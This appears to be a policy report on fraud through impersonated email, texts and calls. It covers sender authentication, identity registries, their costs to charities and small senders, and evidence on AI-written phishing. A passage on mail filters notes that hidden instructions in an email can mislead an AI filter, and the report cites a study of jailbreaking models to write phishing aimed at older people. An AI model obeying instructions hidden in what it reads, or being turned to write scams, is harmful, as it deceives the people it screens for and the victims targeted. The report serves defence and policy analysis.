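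Refunds could make customers less careful about calling back, but there is little sign of this so far. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms rejected 3% of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months, although some firms told Frontier Economics that this ground for refusal was hard to use. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the refund policy, so most people could hardly have been relying on it.

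When the 159 hotline launched in 2021, Which? worried that banks might use it as a reason to refund fewer victims. The Monzo ruling, on payments made before the new rules, shows how failing to check could reduce a victim's refund. Mandatory refunds limit this risk and give banks a reason to make checking easier instead of blaming customers who didn't check.

Larger businesses have less protection because British refund rules cover only individuals, very small businesses and charities. According to UK Finance, victims of scammers posing as chief executives or other senior managers got back 20% of their losses in 2025, while victims of police and bank impersonation got back 80%. Arup's loss was also more than 200 times the British refund limit. A company of that size is unlikely to get a refund, so it relies on the call-back to stop the payment.

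Phone companies and online platforms don't contribute to the refunds, so a phone company that delivers a spoofed call has no direct financial stake in whether the customer pays the scammer. UK Finance attributes 17% of cases and 28% of losses in 2025 to contact by phone or text, and 66% of cases and 32% of losses to online sources. The Payment Systems Regulator has called for a "step-change" from technology and phone companies, and plans to publish figures at the end of 2026 on which platforms scammers use to reach their victims.

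## Dealing with impersonators who pass the checks

Staff need to call back because a message can pass every technical check and still come from an impostor. For email, Herr and Levine write that DMARC directly combats only "specific forms of exact-domain spoofing" and that content analysis is outside its scope. Suppose a scammer registers tidewell-billing.example, sets up authentication for it, and sends the clinic a false invoice under the name "Tidewell Imaging". The invoice correctly passes DMARC because the lie is in the display name and the text.

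### Four ways to pass

| Route | What the check correctly confirms | What is false |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike or borrowed name | The sender owns tidewell-billing.example | The connection with Tidewell |
| Hijacked account | The email came from Tidewell's real mailbox | The identity of the person writing |
| Fraudulently registered sender | A registered customer may use this number or sender name | The customer's identity or purpose |
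| Private account on an open platform | The account holder sent the message | The name and photo on the profile |

In 2025, Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company that also filters email, analysed attempted thefts and found that scammers using false names sought most of the money. Scammers tried to steal $123.5 million in these emails, an average of about $49,000 per attempt, which implies roughly 2,500 attempts. The clinic's $48,000 invoice would have been typical. Cloudflare thinks scammers choose amounts that are worth stealing but small enough to avoid approval by senior managers. A company that requires call-backs only above a high threshold would therefore miss many of these requests.

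Some scammers also invent an email conversation to support a false invoice. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), from an industry association that collects reports of phishing, describes a gang that sends companies false invoices for executive coaching. Below the invoice is a fabricated email exchange between the coaching firm and one of the targeted company's executives. Sender authentication checks only the message that arrives, not older messages quoted inside it.

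A hijacked account is more convincing, because the address and often the conversation are real. *Out of Character*, by Darktrace, which sells email security, examines phishing emails that probably came from suppliers' compromised accounts. All of them passed SPF, and some also passed DKIM and DMARC. The subject lines mentioned routine statements and proposals, without the usual urgency, and Microsoft's filter did not rate the emails as spam. Cloudflare intercepted another attack, in which a scammer had joined a genuine email conversation and tried to steal $5.5 million.

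Fraudulent registration is the route behind many misused call attestations. Text registries face the same risk if a front company gets through their vetting.

Social media and messaging apps often don't check the displayed names on private accounts. ZeroFox, a security company that contributes to APWG's report, classed 32.7% of the social media threats it found in the second quarter of 2026 as impersonation. It also found 571% more threats in advertisements on Meta's platforms than in the previous quarter, but without a published count, this doesn't show how common they are. In Singapore, more than half of scam cases now begin on messaging platforms and social media, where no telecoms register applies.

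### How much phishing passes DMARC

Darktrace (2026) detected 32 million phishing emails among its customers in 2025 and found that 70% passed DMARC. In an earlier Darktrace analysis of 17.8 million phishing emails, 62% passed, according to Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024).

These figures are good evidence that a DMARC pass is little assurance of an email's honesty, but poor evidence that DMARC is failing, because successful blocking can raise the percentage that pass. Suppose 50 of 100 phishing emails pass DMARC and the other 50 fail because they spoof a real domain. If mail providers block 40 of the spoofed emails before anyone counts them, the pass rate rises from 50% to 83%, even though fewer phishing emails get through. Darktrace didn't explain in its announcement how much mail other filters had removed before its software checked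 the rest.

New domains account for a small part of the phishing that passes DMARC. Darktrace linked more than 1.6 million of the 32 million emails, or about 5%, to newly created domains. Even if all of these passed DMARC, they would make up only about 7% of the 22.4 million that did. The rest must have come from older domains, hijacked accounts or legitimate services that scammers misused, but the announcement doesn't give a figure for each.

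Cloudflare's figure of 46% of emails failing DMARC may not contradict Darktrace's, although it appears to. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found* describes the sample only as 450 million emails. If that sample includes ordinary mail, the other 54% doesn't show how much phishing passes DMARC.

### What AI adds to written messages

Researchers have tested AI-written phishing by sending harmless imitations to volunteers or employees and counting clicks. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), people clicked on 30–44% of emails written by a GPT model, which was more than the 19–28% for generic phishing emails but well below the 69–79% for emails that people wrote using a set of psychological rules.

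A year later, AI seemed to have closed the gap with human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues divided 101 participants into four groups in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), a journal version of work first released in 2024. An automated AI tool researched its targets online, with accurate results in 88% of cases, and wrote each person an email. Its emails had a click rate of 54%, the same as those written by human experts, compared with 12% for existing scam emails. Adding human help raised the AI's rate only to 56%. The groups averaged about 25 people, so one extra click would move a group's rate by around four percentage points. The study shows that AI did much better than the existing scam emails, but it was too small to establish that AI and experts were equally good.

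The largest test of personalised phishing so far suggests that human experts still had an advantage, at least over modest AI models. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 university employees. The AI searched the web for each person's email address, summarised what it found and wrote a tailored message.

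| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper gives a click rate of 10.0% for the first row, calculated from emails sent rather than delivered. That makes little difference, but who received each kind of email matters more. Everyone who got a tailored email had some public information online, while most people who got a generic one had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information, and the click rates in those subgroups ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, averaging about 6%. Against this fairer baseline, AI tailoring still raised the click rate, but from about 6% to 10% rather than from 4%.

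More information about a target did not make the emails more effective. People with the longest profiles clicked 6.3% of the time, compared with over 12% for everyone else. The AI tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the specific details that made emails based on shorter ones convincing. People with long profiles may also be more careful, although their click rate on generic emails was not significantly different from everyone else's.

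The AI's results were probably lower because the researchers used small models that run on a single graphics card, far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and because the staff had received training and a warning a week before the first emails. On the other hand, the university's spam filter let every message through by arrangement, so the experiment tested the staff and not the whole defence. The human writer was a senior researcher who specialises in phishing, so 24.2% is a demanding standard.

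Older people are a particular concern because they lose so much money to fraud. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked. One of them, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. No group received emails written by people, so the test shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people but not that it works better than ordinary phishing.

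Evidence on texts is more limited. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), a pilot with 25 people, participants said they would click on 28% of messages written by GPT-4 and 21% of messages written by students under time pressure. The difference could easily be due to chance. Participants did no better than guessing at identifying which messages came from AI.

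None of these experiments measured stolen money. After clicking, the victim usually still has to enter a password or approve a payment. The click rates are useful for comparing emails within one experiment, but multiplying them by the number of emails scammers send would not give a sensible estimate of losses.

### Cloned voices

People are poor at recognising cloned voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners who heard a real speaker and a clone of that speaker judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was artificial, listeners recognised AI voices only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

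*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reached a similar conclusion with cheap cloning tools that needed only limited recordings of the speaker. Listeners tended to label the clones as human. Training may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a short course changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial speech but did not make their answers more accurate. The researchers hope better courses could teach people to use those differences in brain response. Until one does, a company would do better to spend the training time practising call-backs.

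These experiments used recordings. On a live call, the person answering can notice that a request is out of character or ask about something only the real caller would know. But they may also be frightened and in a hurry, which could help the impersonator and which no listening test reproduces.

### Does AI play a part in half of bank scams?

The experiments show what AI can do, but not how often scammers use it. A widely repeated estimate is that half of bank scams involve AI. *AI is used in half of bank scams* (Rueger, 2025), a Fortune article, supports its headline with one remark by the chief risk officer of a Canadian bank, who said that AI-powered scams made up "nearly half of all fraud attempts". The article gives no sample, time period or definition of an AI-powered scam.

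PwC's *Scams in the Age of AI* (2025) gives a similar number, crediting Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, with the finding that more than half of reported scams in banking involve "some form of AI". The earlier figure covers attempted scams and this one covers reported scams. Most attempts fail and victims don't report every success, so the two figures support each other less than they seem to. "Some form of AI" could also cover anything from a live video forgery to a scammer correcting the grammar of an old template.

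Two articles also describe the same survey figures differently. The figures come from a 2025 survey for Alloy, which sells identity checks to banks, and were 28% for AI bank impersonation, 21% for cloned voices and 18% for synthetic identities. eWeek's *85% of Americans Fear AI-Powered Scams* (2025) presents these as the threats that worry people most, while EMARKETER's *AI-driven scams erode consumer trust in banks* presents the percentages as the shares of people who had experienced each one. At least one article has probably misdescribed the question. Even if respondents were reporting experiences, they would have needed to know that AI was involved, and the experiments on texts and voices suggest that people often can't tell.

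Security companies look for signs of AI in the messages themselves. Darktrace reports that the share of phishing emails using "novel social engineering techniques" rose from 32% to 38% in 2025, and the share with long messages rose from 27% to 33%. Scammers' use of AI might well explain both increases, but so might scammers learning on their own that longer messages work.

There is better evidence that criminals use AI at all. Heiding and Lermen cite OpenAI's report that it disrupted more than forty malicious networks using its models, and a Reuters investigation into scam compounds in Southeast Asia where captives had to use language models to deceive victims. Neither source estimates the share of all scams that use AI. To estimate it credibly, investigators would need to take a random sample of confirmed frauds and use seized computers or AI companies' records to find out how the scammers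 made the messages. Until somebody does this, a regulator shouldn't base a cost estimate on the figure of "half".

### Why identities matter more when messages are cheap

Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 to produce 4,010 tailored emails with AI, or $0.03 each. Their human writer took seven minutes per email, which comes to $2.33 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. The person wrote better emails, but each click on them cost almost $10, compared with about $0.30 for the AI.

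The scammer still needs a domain, number, sender name or account to send from. The profit from one such identity is roughly:

```
emails sent before shutdown × (average income per email − cost per email) − cost of the identity
```

Suppose one recipient in 10,000 loses $1,000, so each email brings in $0.10 on average, and that an identity costs $70. These numbers are invented, apart from the cost of an AI email. A scammer who writes emails by hand loses over $2 on each one. With AI, the scammer makes $0.07 per email and recovers the $70 after 1,000 emails. The scammer loses $35 if the domain's registrar shuts it down after 500 emails, but makes $280 if the shutdown comes after 5,000.

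Making AI even cheaper would change little. If each email cost nothing, the scammer would break even after 700 emails instead of 1,000, but if an identity cost $700, it would take 10,000. Once AI has made messages almost free, the people who issue and withdraw identities have much more influence over the scammer's profits than anyone trying to make AI more expensive.

The same calculation shows that vetting won't help much against business email scams that request bank transfers. Fortra, another APWG contributor, found that these scams requested an average of $61,732 in the second quarter of 2026. If only one such email in a thousand succeeds, each is worth about $62 on average, and the scammer recovers the $700 cost of an identity after 12 emails. A business can't rely on a registrar to act that quickly, so it depends on its own call-backs to stop this kind of fraud.

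Hijacking an account also spares the attacker the cost of vetting, because the real owner has already passed it. Cloudflare describes a criminal service, since disrupted, that charged $355 for 30 days' access to tools for stealing Microsoft 365 logins. One subscription could yield several genuine identities. Shutting down a hijacked account also cuts off its owner, so the provider needs a quick way to remove the thief and return the account.

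Domain names look like the weakest point. Registering a sender name in Singapore takes weeks, whereas people can usually buy a domain within minutes. Heiding and Lermen propose that the law require registrars to verify their customers' identities. Fortra traced 39% of the domains in the business email scams it examined to three registrars: NameCheap, NameSilo and Dynadot. The figures aren't adjusted for the registrars' sizes, so they don't show that these three are careless, but they suggest that a regulator could address a good part of the problem by dealing with a few companies.

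Withdrawing identities quickly may be more practical than checking every buyer, but there is very little public evidence about how fast it happens. Even the FCC's two-day deadline for blocking a removed phone company starts only after an investigation. Anyone running a register should publish the time from the first credible report to the shutdown, the number of messages sent in between, and how often the same customer returns under another name. The last figure matters because shutdowns achieve little if replacements are easy to get, as they seem to be for American robocallers.

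### Whether AI also weakens identity checks

The economic argument assumes that AI doesn't also make verified identities cheap. PYMNTS's *GenAI Fuels New Wave of Sophisticated Financial Fraud* cites an FBI report that AI can fake images such as a driver's licence. A registrar or phone company that accepts an uploaded photo as proof of identity should expect forgeries. The FBI report shows that criminals can make such images, but not how often the images get through vetting. No public study seems to have measured this for domains, phone numbers or sender names.

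The danger depends on the kind of check. A more convincing fake image doesn't help an applicant whose business number is missing from the official record. Australia's check of the contact email in its business register should also stop applicants who use forged documents, but perhaps not a scammer who has hijacked the company's mailbox.

Fraudulent registration doesn't require AI, since a front company can register with genuine papers. AI seems likely to make weak document checks easier to pass with forgeries, while checks against independent records should hold up better. Registries should test their checks by occasionally submitting forged applications and recording how many their reviewers accept.

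### Checks on new senders

Mail systems can treat email from new domains as more suspicious. This would catch at most about 5% of the phishing in Darktrace's data. It is still worth doing, because domain age is easy to check and AI can't change it by improving the message, although a scammer can wait until the domain is no longer new. The check would also affect legitimate email from new businesses, so a warning or a short delay makes more sense than a block.

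The clinic could get more protection by checking whether a sender is new to the clinic itself. Its mail system might hold a list of suppliers and their usual domains. An email from "Tidewell Imaging" at an unfamiliar domain would then get a warning, even if the domain were ten years old. Scammers will adapt to this too. Fortra has seen an increase in emails that seem designed to avoid filters that look for executives' names in the sender field.

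### Stronger logins

Stronger logins help protect accounts from hijacking, which matters because neither DMARC nor a check on new senders can catch messages from a hijacked account. A common method is to ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Cloudflare warns that criminal services now get around this by placing a fake site between the user and the real one. When the user logs in and enters the code, the criminal captures the session token, the data that keeps the user logged in.

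Passkeys and hardware security keys resist this kind of fake site because they respond only to the real site's domain. They don't stop another attack Cloudflare describes, in which malicious software steals session tokens from an infected computer after the user has logged in. Account providers therefore need to end suspicious sessions and ask for a new login before someone changes payment details or sets up automatic forwarding. The account at risk may also belong to Tidewell rather than the clinic. The clinic can secure its own mailboxes completely and still receive a false invoice from a supplier that hasn't secured its mailboxes.

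### Filters that read the message

Researchers disagree about how well AI can detect malicious emails by reading them. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* found that language models were good at recognising malicious intent, often slightly less accurate than people but sometimes better. Heiding and Lermen are more pessimistic, pointing out that an honest message and a malicious one can have identical text, that attackers can test their emails on the same models, and that hidden instructions in an email can mislead an AI filter.

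Both positions are reasonable because they concern different scams. A message that asks for a password on a strange website contains many signs that a filter can detect. "Please use our new account number" could come from the real Tidewell or from a thief in its mailbox, and even a skilled reader couldn't tell which from the text. Fortra also reports more scams that begin with an ordinary business question and send the harmful link only after the victim replies, so the first email contains nothing to detect.

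Filters can do better by comparing a message with the sender's past behaviour. If Tidewell has used one bank account for six years, a new account number is unusual even in an otherwise normal email. A login from an unfamiliar device just before the email was sent is also unusual, though Tidewell's provider can see that and the clinic can't. Darktrace recommends this kind of monitoring, which it sells. Cloudflare, which also sells filtering, acknowledges that requests in hijacked conversations look like everyday business to automated systems, and it stresses the role of human analysts. Real suppliers do change banks, so a behavioural warning is most useful as a trigger for the bookkeeper's call-back.

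### When a "verified" mark helps a scammer

Some mail programs show a company's logo or a tick beside authenticated email from approved brands, and phone companies can do something similar for calls. A bank's customers might learn to distrust any message without such a mark, including one from a lookalike domain that passes DMARC.

A scammer who obtains a mark could become more convincing. A hijacked account at an approved company might display the company's logo, and a front company that passes careless vetting might get a tick. The recipient may then take "verified" to mean that the message is honest, which a DMARC pass doesn't show.

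There seems to be no public experiment that measures the effect of a verified mark on a fraudulent email, so the evidence on how much this matters is indirect. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 AI-written phishing emails, and those with more credible senders tended to seem less suspicious (a correlation of −0.44), as did personalised ones (−0.49). This makes it plausible that a verified mark could falsely reassure people, but the study did not test logos or ticks, and a correlation between ratings doesn't prove that a credible sender caused the lower suspicion.

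Whether a mark does more good than harm depends on what share of scams obtain it. Suppose people click on 4% of scam emails before a mark is introduced, or 40 per 1,000. Afterwards, they are warier of unmarked emails and click on only 3% of unmarked scams, but they click on 10% of scams that carry the mark. If 5% of scam emails carry it, total clicks fall to about 34 per 1,000. If 20% carry it, clicks rise to 44. At these invented rates, the mark does more harm than good once more than about one in seven scam emails carries it. If people don't notice when the mark is missing, they click on unmarked scams as often as before and on marked scams more often, so the mark only does harm.

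A mail provider could replace the invented rates with measured ones by adding a mark to half of the simulated phishing emails in a training exercise. It would also need to compare clicks on unmarked emails before and after people got used to the mark, because any benefit would appear there. In the meantime, wording the mark more precisely would reduce the risk. "Sent from tidewell-billing.example, first contact" gives the bookkeeper two facts to compare with the contract, whereas a tick beside "Tidewell Imaging" encourages them to stop checking.

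## Limiting the cost to legitimate senders

A "first contact" warning helps the clinic's bookkeeper, but it also appears on the first email from every honest new supplier. Default distrust burdens legitimate senders in two ways. To become verified, they pay fees, go through vetting, spend staff time and sometimes replace equipment. If they haven't enrolled, or a check goes wrong, they lose messages to false positives. The lost messages may well be the larger burden, but they are much harder to measure than fees because a sender often never learns that a message went astray.

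### What registration costs

The most detailed price list is for businesses that text Americans from ordinary numbers. The messaging provider Twilio's guide, *What pricing and fees are associated with the A2P 10DLC service?*, lists a registration fee of $4.50 for businesses that send fewer than 6,000 messages a day and $46 for larger senders, which includes extra vetting. Each campaign costs $15 to review, plus a monthly fee of $10 in most cases, $3 for charities and $1.50 for small senders whose texts serve several purposes. Bandwidth's *Costs associated with 10DLC* also lists a $3 monthly fee for charities, but Vonage lists $5.

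Waiting times are less certain. Twilio's *Direct Standard and Low-Volume Standard Registration Guide* gives 10–15 days for a campaign review in one place and two to three weeks in another, while Twilio's *A2P 10DLC Campaign Vetting FAQ* gives up to five business days. A sender with a deadline should allow at least three weeks. A manual check of the business's details, if needed, adds at least seven business days.

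Senders can end up paying extra for mistakes, including a reviewer's. Vonage charges another $15 each time a campaign is sent back for changes and needs a new review. An appeal about the business's own registration costs $11, even if it succeeds. Twilio keeps the $15 when a campaign fails review.

Short codes cost far more. The Short Code Registry's *What is a short code?* lists prices of $500 a month for a random number and $1,000 a month for a chosen one, with no refund even if no phone company agrees to activate the code. T-Mobile's set-up fee adds $500, according to Apeiron's *Shortcode Fee Structure*. Twilio expects its own review to take a few weeks and the phone companies' approval to take another four to eight weeks.

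Registering a sender name in Singapore costs S$545 once, plus S$218 a year for each name, according to SGNIC's *Overview of SMS Sender ID Registry*. Registration in Australia is free for organisations with an Australian business number, according to Smstools, although ACMA's *Become a participating telco* says "there may be fees in future".

### The same fees for a charity and a bank

Suppose a charity sends 500 texts a month, or 6,000 a year, and a bank sends 2 million a month, or 24 million a year. The charity needs one campaign or sender name and the bank needs five. Both have a local business number and pass every review the first time.

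| Route | Typical wait | Charity's first-year fees | Bank's first-year fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary number, US | One to three weeks | $55.50 (0.93 cents a text) | $721 (0.003 cents a text) |
| One random short code, US | Two to three months | $6,500 ($1.08 a text) | $6,500 (0.027 cents a text) |
| Sender name, Singapore | About 19 days | S$763 (12.7 cents a text) | S$1,635 (0.007 cents a text) |
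| Sender name, Australia | Depends on the provider | None | None |

With an ordinary American number, registration costs the charity about 300 times as much per text as it costs the bank. The gap narrows once delivery is included, because phone companies charge a further 0.3 or 0.4 cents per text on the three largest networks, according to Vonage. At 0.3 cents, the charity pays a total of about 1.2 cents per text and the bank about 0.3, excluding what each pays its messaging provider.

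The $55.50 is unlikely to stop a charity from texting. Staff time probably matters more. If someone paid $25 an hour spends an eight-hour day on the forms, the charity's cost rises by $200, or 3.3 cents a text. For the bank, even a hundred such days would add less than a tenth of a cent a text.

Larger companies don't always pay the higher fee either. According to Twilio's *Programmable Messaging and A2P 10DLC*, companies in the Russell 3000, an index of American shares, can register as low-volume senders and still send 200,000 messages a day to T-Mobile's customers. A bank in the index could therefore register for $4.50, the same as the charity.

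### Genuine texts and calls treated as suspect

VIVIFI, a company that texts customers in Singapore, tells them that messages from unregistered companies all appear in one "Likely-SCAM" thread, mixed with real scams. A customer has to open the thread and work out which messages are genuine.

SGNIC reports that some registered organisations never finished the paperwork their aggregator required, so the aggregator either refused their texts or sent them to the "Likely-SCAM" thread. The same happens to texts that an organisation sends before its registration takes effect, or with the wrong capital letters in its name. SGNIC advises sending a test message first. It doesn't publish how many genuine texts aggregators refuse or mislabel, which is the figure a regulator would most need.

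Australia has removed one of these causes. ACMA's *Sending text messages with your business or organisation name* explains that its register treats "ABC" and "abc" as the same name. The register also lets several organisations use the same name if each has a valid claim to it, which avoids Singapore's race to register first. However, texts from two organisations may then appear in the same thread.

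Small organisations are the most likely to miss a new rule. About five weeks before the Australian label began, ACMA warned in *Small businesses and community groups urged to act before SMS changes* (2026) that some might not realise the rule applied to them. It listed dentists, GPs, schools and childcare centres among the organisations that use sender names. ACMA also predicted that some customers would ignore or delete texts labelled "Unverified". Testing that prediction will require figures on missed appointments or unanswered texts.

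The evidence on calls is also thin. Nobody seems to know how common T-Mobile's problem with forwarded calls is, since the FCC had to ask. The best evidence on medical calls is indirect. The Congressional Research Service lists prescription reminders among the lawful uses of robocalls. A phone company that blocked every call with a C-level attestation would stop mostly ordinary calls, and some of the few robocalls it stopped could be reminders that patients wanted.

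### Small mail operators

Passing authentication doesn't guarantee that a large provider will accept the mail. Sean Kamath, who runs two mail servers for his family, commented on Berezin's survey that Google usually marks their mail as spam and that Microsoft's Hotmail claims to have the server on a block list. Kamath had considered asking receivers to quarantine mail that fails authentication but feared making matters worse. Berezin replied that the policy was safer than it felt, since it would mainly hurt mailing-list posts.

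Small email operators are becoming rarer. In 2016, 44.6% of the popular domains that receive mail ran their own server. By July 2026, only 22.4% did, and Google and Microsoft together received mail for 38.6%. The sender rules of 2024 can't explain all of this, because a researcher had already noticed the decline by about 2020. Convenience probably explains much of it. Still, each operator that leaves makes the remaining ones more dependent on Google's and Microsoft's filters.

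Kamath also lacked time. An organisation can hire someone to read DMARC reports, but a hobbyist who maintains servers in the evenings may never get round to it. A provider that wants small operators to enforce their policies could send them a plain-language summary of what failed.

### Small phone companies

Smaller phone companies can pay for call signing and get little benefit from it. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance told the FCC that their members had spent considerable time and money on STIR/SHAKEN, but that older equipment elsewhere on the route stripped the signatures. The largest carriers connect to one another over IP, so signatures on calls between them stay intact. TNS's figures fit this account, since calls between large carriers are far more likely to arrive signed than calls between smaller ones. If phones begin to show which calls are verified, a business might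 leave its small phone company for a large one to get its calls answered.

The two associations want a firm deadline for connecting networks over IP, with the companies that carry or receive the most calls going first. They expect their members to save money by retiring old equipment, but they gave no figures for the saving or for the cost of the upgrade.

Other proposals would add fixed costs. The Congressional Research Service reports that a bill before Congress would make phone companies post a bond before doing business. Under the FCC's proposed penalty of $1,000 a call, a signing fault that affected 50 calls could cost a small company $50,000.

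### What the FCC counted

The FCC's May 2026 notice covers costs and benefits in three paragraphs. For the benefits, it cites $948 million in phone fraud reported to the Federal Trade Commission in 2024, with a median loss of $1,500. It also cites a survey by Hiya, which sells call protection, in which 15% of respondents had lost money to a phone scam in the past year. The average American loss was $682.

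These sources imply very different totals. If 15% of roughly 260 million American adults each lost $682, the total would be about $27 billion, or 28 times the reported figure. Many victims never report a fraud, but survey respondents may also misremember when a loss happened or count things that weren't scams. Neither source shows how much was lost through calls that the new rules would stop.

The FCC gives no dollar estimate of the costs. It expects them to be minimal for companies that already take their obligations seriously, and asks what small companies would have to pay. It accepts that phone companies may lose revenue if there are fewer calls, but thinks they will recover it as people start to trust phone calls again.

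The cost-benefit section leaves out lawful calls that companies would block by mistake, even though the FCC asks about them elsewhere in the notice. The FCC counts people's greater willingness to answer genuine calls as a benefit, so it should count genuine calls that never ring as a cost. Suppose each one costs $10 on average in rearranged appointments and wasted time. A million wrongly blocked calls would then cancel out $10 million of prevented fraud, about 1% of the reported losses. If that invented figure were right, the rule could still be worthwhile despite many mistakes, provided that it does prevent fraud. But a few mistakes, such as blocking a call from a hospital, would do far more harm than the average.

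### Callers who need to hide or change a number

American law prohibits misleading caller ID only when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongly obtain something of value, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Phone companies can't verify a caller's intent, so they check credentials. A doctor who calls from a personal mobile but shows the surgery's number is acting lawfully, but may look much like a spoofer to the phone company.

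A domestic-violence shelter can hide its number from the person it calls without hiding it from the phone company. British calls, for example, carry a Network Number as well as the number shown on the recipient's screen. But French phone companies already hide some numbers they can't verify, and British ones will do the same. If people learn to associate a hidden number with a failed check, they may stop answering the shelter's calls. Phones could avoid this by showing "withheld by the caller" and "could not be verified" as separate messages.

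Verified names can also put people in danger, because an abuser who shares a phone with a victim may see that a shelter is calling. The FCC's proposal to show verified caller information alongside an A rating therefore needs to let callers pass the check while showing a neutral name or no name.

### Relay services for deaf callers

Relay services help people with hearing or speech disabilities use the phone, for instance through a sign-language interpreter on video. In some services, the caller connects to a relay centre, which then places a second call to the person they want to reach. Hamilton Relay told the FCC that phone companies grade this second call inconsistently. Convo, a video relay company, said its phone company planned to give its users' calls a C and that it had no commercially feasible way to prevent this. A deaf customer's call to a bank would then get the same grade as a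 call from an unknown caller abroad.

Sorenson, another relay company, wants the FCC to require an A for calls from certified video and captioning services. Convo would prefer that certified companies hold their own signing permits. The FCC asks whether such measures would give scammers a loophole.

Whether relay calls should automatically get an A grade depends on the service. Video relay users must register and verify their identity and address, and their relay company assigns them a number. They are probably better vetted than many ordinary phone customers, so an A would be accurate. Other services have no registered users and accept calls from anyone who dials 711. Giving those calls an automatic A would mean vouching for people nobody has identified. It would be more honest to give them a lower grade and tell phone companies not to block or label calls because of that grade.

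### Foreign and anonymous senders

Singapore requires foreign senders to set up a local branch or subsidiary, which means they must also meet the disclosure requirements of its company law. Australia instead accepts a trademark or an entry in an official register in the sender's home country. This is easier, but Smstools still charges senders without an Australian business number €50 per name and €25 a month, or €350 in the first year for one name.

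An industry project called Cross Border Call Authentication aims to let phone companies verify calls from countries that haven't adopted STIR/SHAKEN. Somos, which manages toll-free numbers, argues that a caller's location shouldn't matter if an authorised American company takes responsibility for the call. The FCC is more cautious and asks whether American authorities would have the power to deal with misuse by companies abroad.

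Email is the easiest of the three for anonymous speakers, because passing DMARC requires control of a domain but doesn't require the owner to publish a name. Automated texts are harder to send anonymously, because Twilio makes even students and hobbyists register before they text Americans from its ordinary numbers. People without a tax number can register as sole proprietors, but they still have to identify themselves to the provider.

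A tenants' group may want to text its neighbours about a landlord without naming its organisers. It can keep their names out of the messages, but the provider will have a record of them that a leak or a court order could expose. The group could still text by hand from an ordinary mobile, which the Singaporean and Australian registers don't cover. A regulator that extended registration to ordinary mobile numbers would close a route for scammers but also take away this option.

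### Gatekeepers and the price of open access

All of these systems give somebody the power to refuse a sender. Reviewers and phone companies have that power over American texts, and Google and Microsoft increasingly have it over email. The systems also collect information about people who have done nothing wrong. Australian phone companies must keep records of their compliance with the register for two years, protect them, and destroy them once they are no longer needed. They must also report requests from organisations that have no Australian business number and failed verification. Other registers should also limit how long companies keep such records, since this safeguard takes little effort to add.

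Letting anyone contact anyone has always burdened recipients. Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, about 13 each, according to the Congressional Research Service, and reported more than $3.5 billion in losses to impostor scams in 2025. Honest callers also have trouble getting through when people stop answering the phone.

ACMA reported that Australians lost nearly A$18 million to text scams in a year, and by June 2026 organisations had registered more than 17,000 sender names. If each name took A$200 of staff time, which is a guess, registration cost about A$3.4 million. To cover that, the register would need to prevent roughly a fifth of one year's losses, and less in later years, when most names are already registered. This estimate leaves out the phone companies' costs and any genuine texts that people ignore.

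There is a good case for making senders as a group pay for verification. It is harder to defend charging a charity hundreds of times as much per text as a bank, or keeping a business's money when no phone company will activate its short code.

### Choices that lower the cost

Separate deadlines for large and small senders should spread registration work better than a single deadline, although no register seems to have tested this. Australia phased in its rules between October 2025 and July 2026, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's *(SMS Sender ID Register) Industry Standard 2025* (2025). Organisations registered about 900 sender names a month in the first four months, then more than 4,000 a month as the deadline approached. Despite the long notice, there was a rush because every sender had the same final date. Such rushes cause delays. In March 2023, Twilio (2023) warned that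 a queue at the outside agency reviewing American text campaigns had pushed waiting times past 15 business days.

IMDA introduced the "Likely-SCAM" label because some organisations needed more time to register. The best argument for labelling texts before blocking them is that people can still find genuine messages that were labelled by mistake, such as the foreign login codes that ScamShield mentions. There are no published figures on how often people do find them. A regulator could sample labelled texts every month and start blocking only when very few of them turn out to be genuine.

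**Free registration.** At their registration deadlines, Australia had about 600 registered names per million people and Singapore about 440. This is consistent with fees putting some senders off, but the two registers differ in too many other ways to be sure. Postman's *More about Sender ID registration*, a guide for Singapore government agencies, gives more direct evidence. It says the fees may not be worth paying for a one-off campaign and suggests borrowing a name that is already registered. Borrowing a name saves money but makes it less clear who is writing. Fees also have an advantage, because they raise a scammer's costs. A register could keep most of that advantage by waiving the fee only for the first name a small organisation registers, provided the organisation passes a check against official records.

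The consumer group Which? asked Ofcom to make providers tell people that they can use independent dispute resolution to contest a blocked message. In the same response, it asked for a stricter duty to stop scam messages, so it apparently saw no conflict between the two. Email lacks a reliable appeals process. Berezin says Microsoft does remove small senders from its block list, but answers some requests with a standard reply or not at all. Registers and mail providers should publish how many appeals they receive, how long they take to answer and how many succeed, and a sender who wins should get the fee back.

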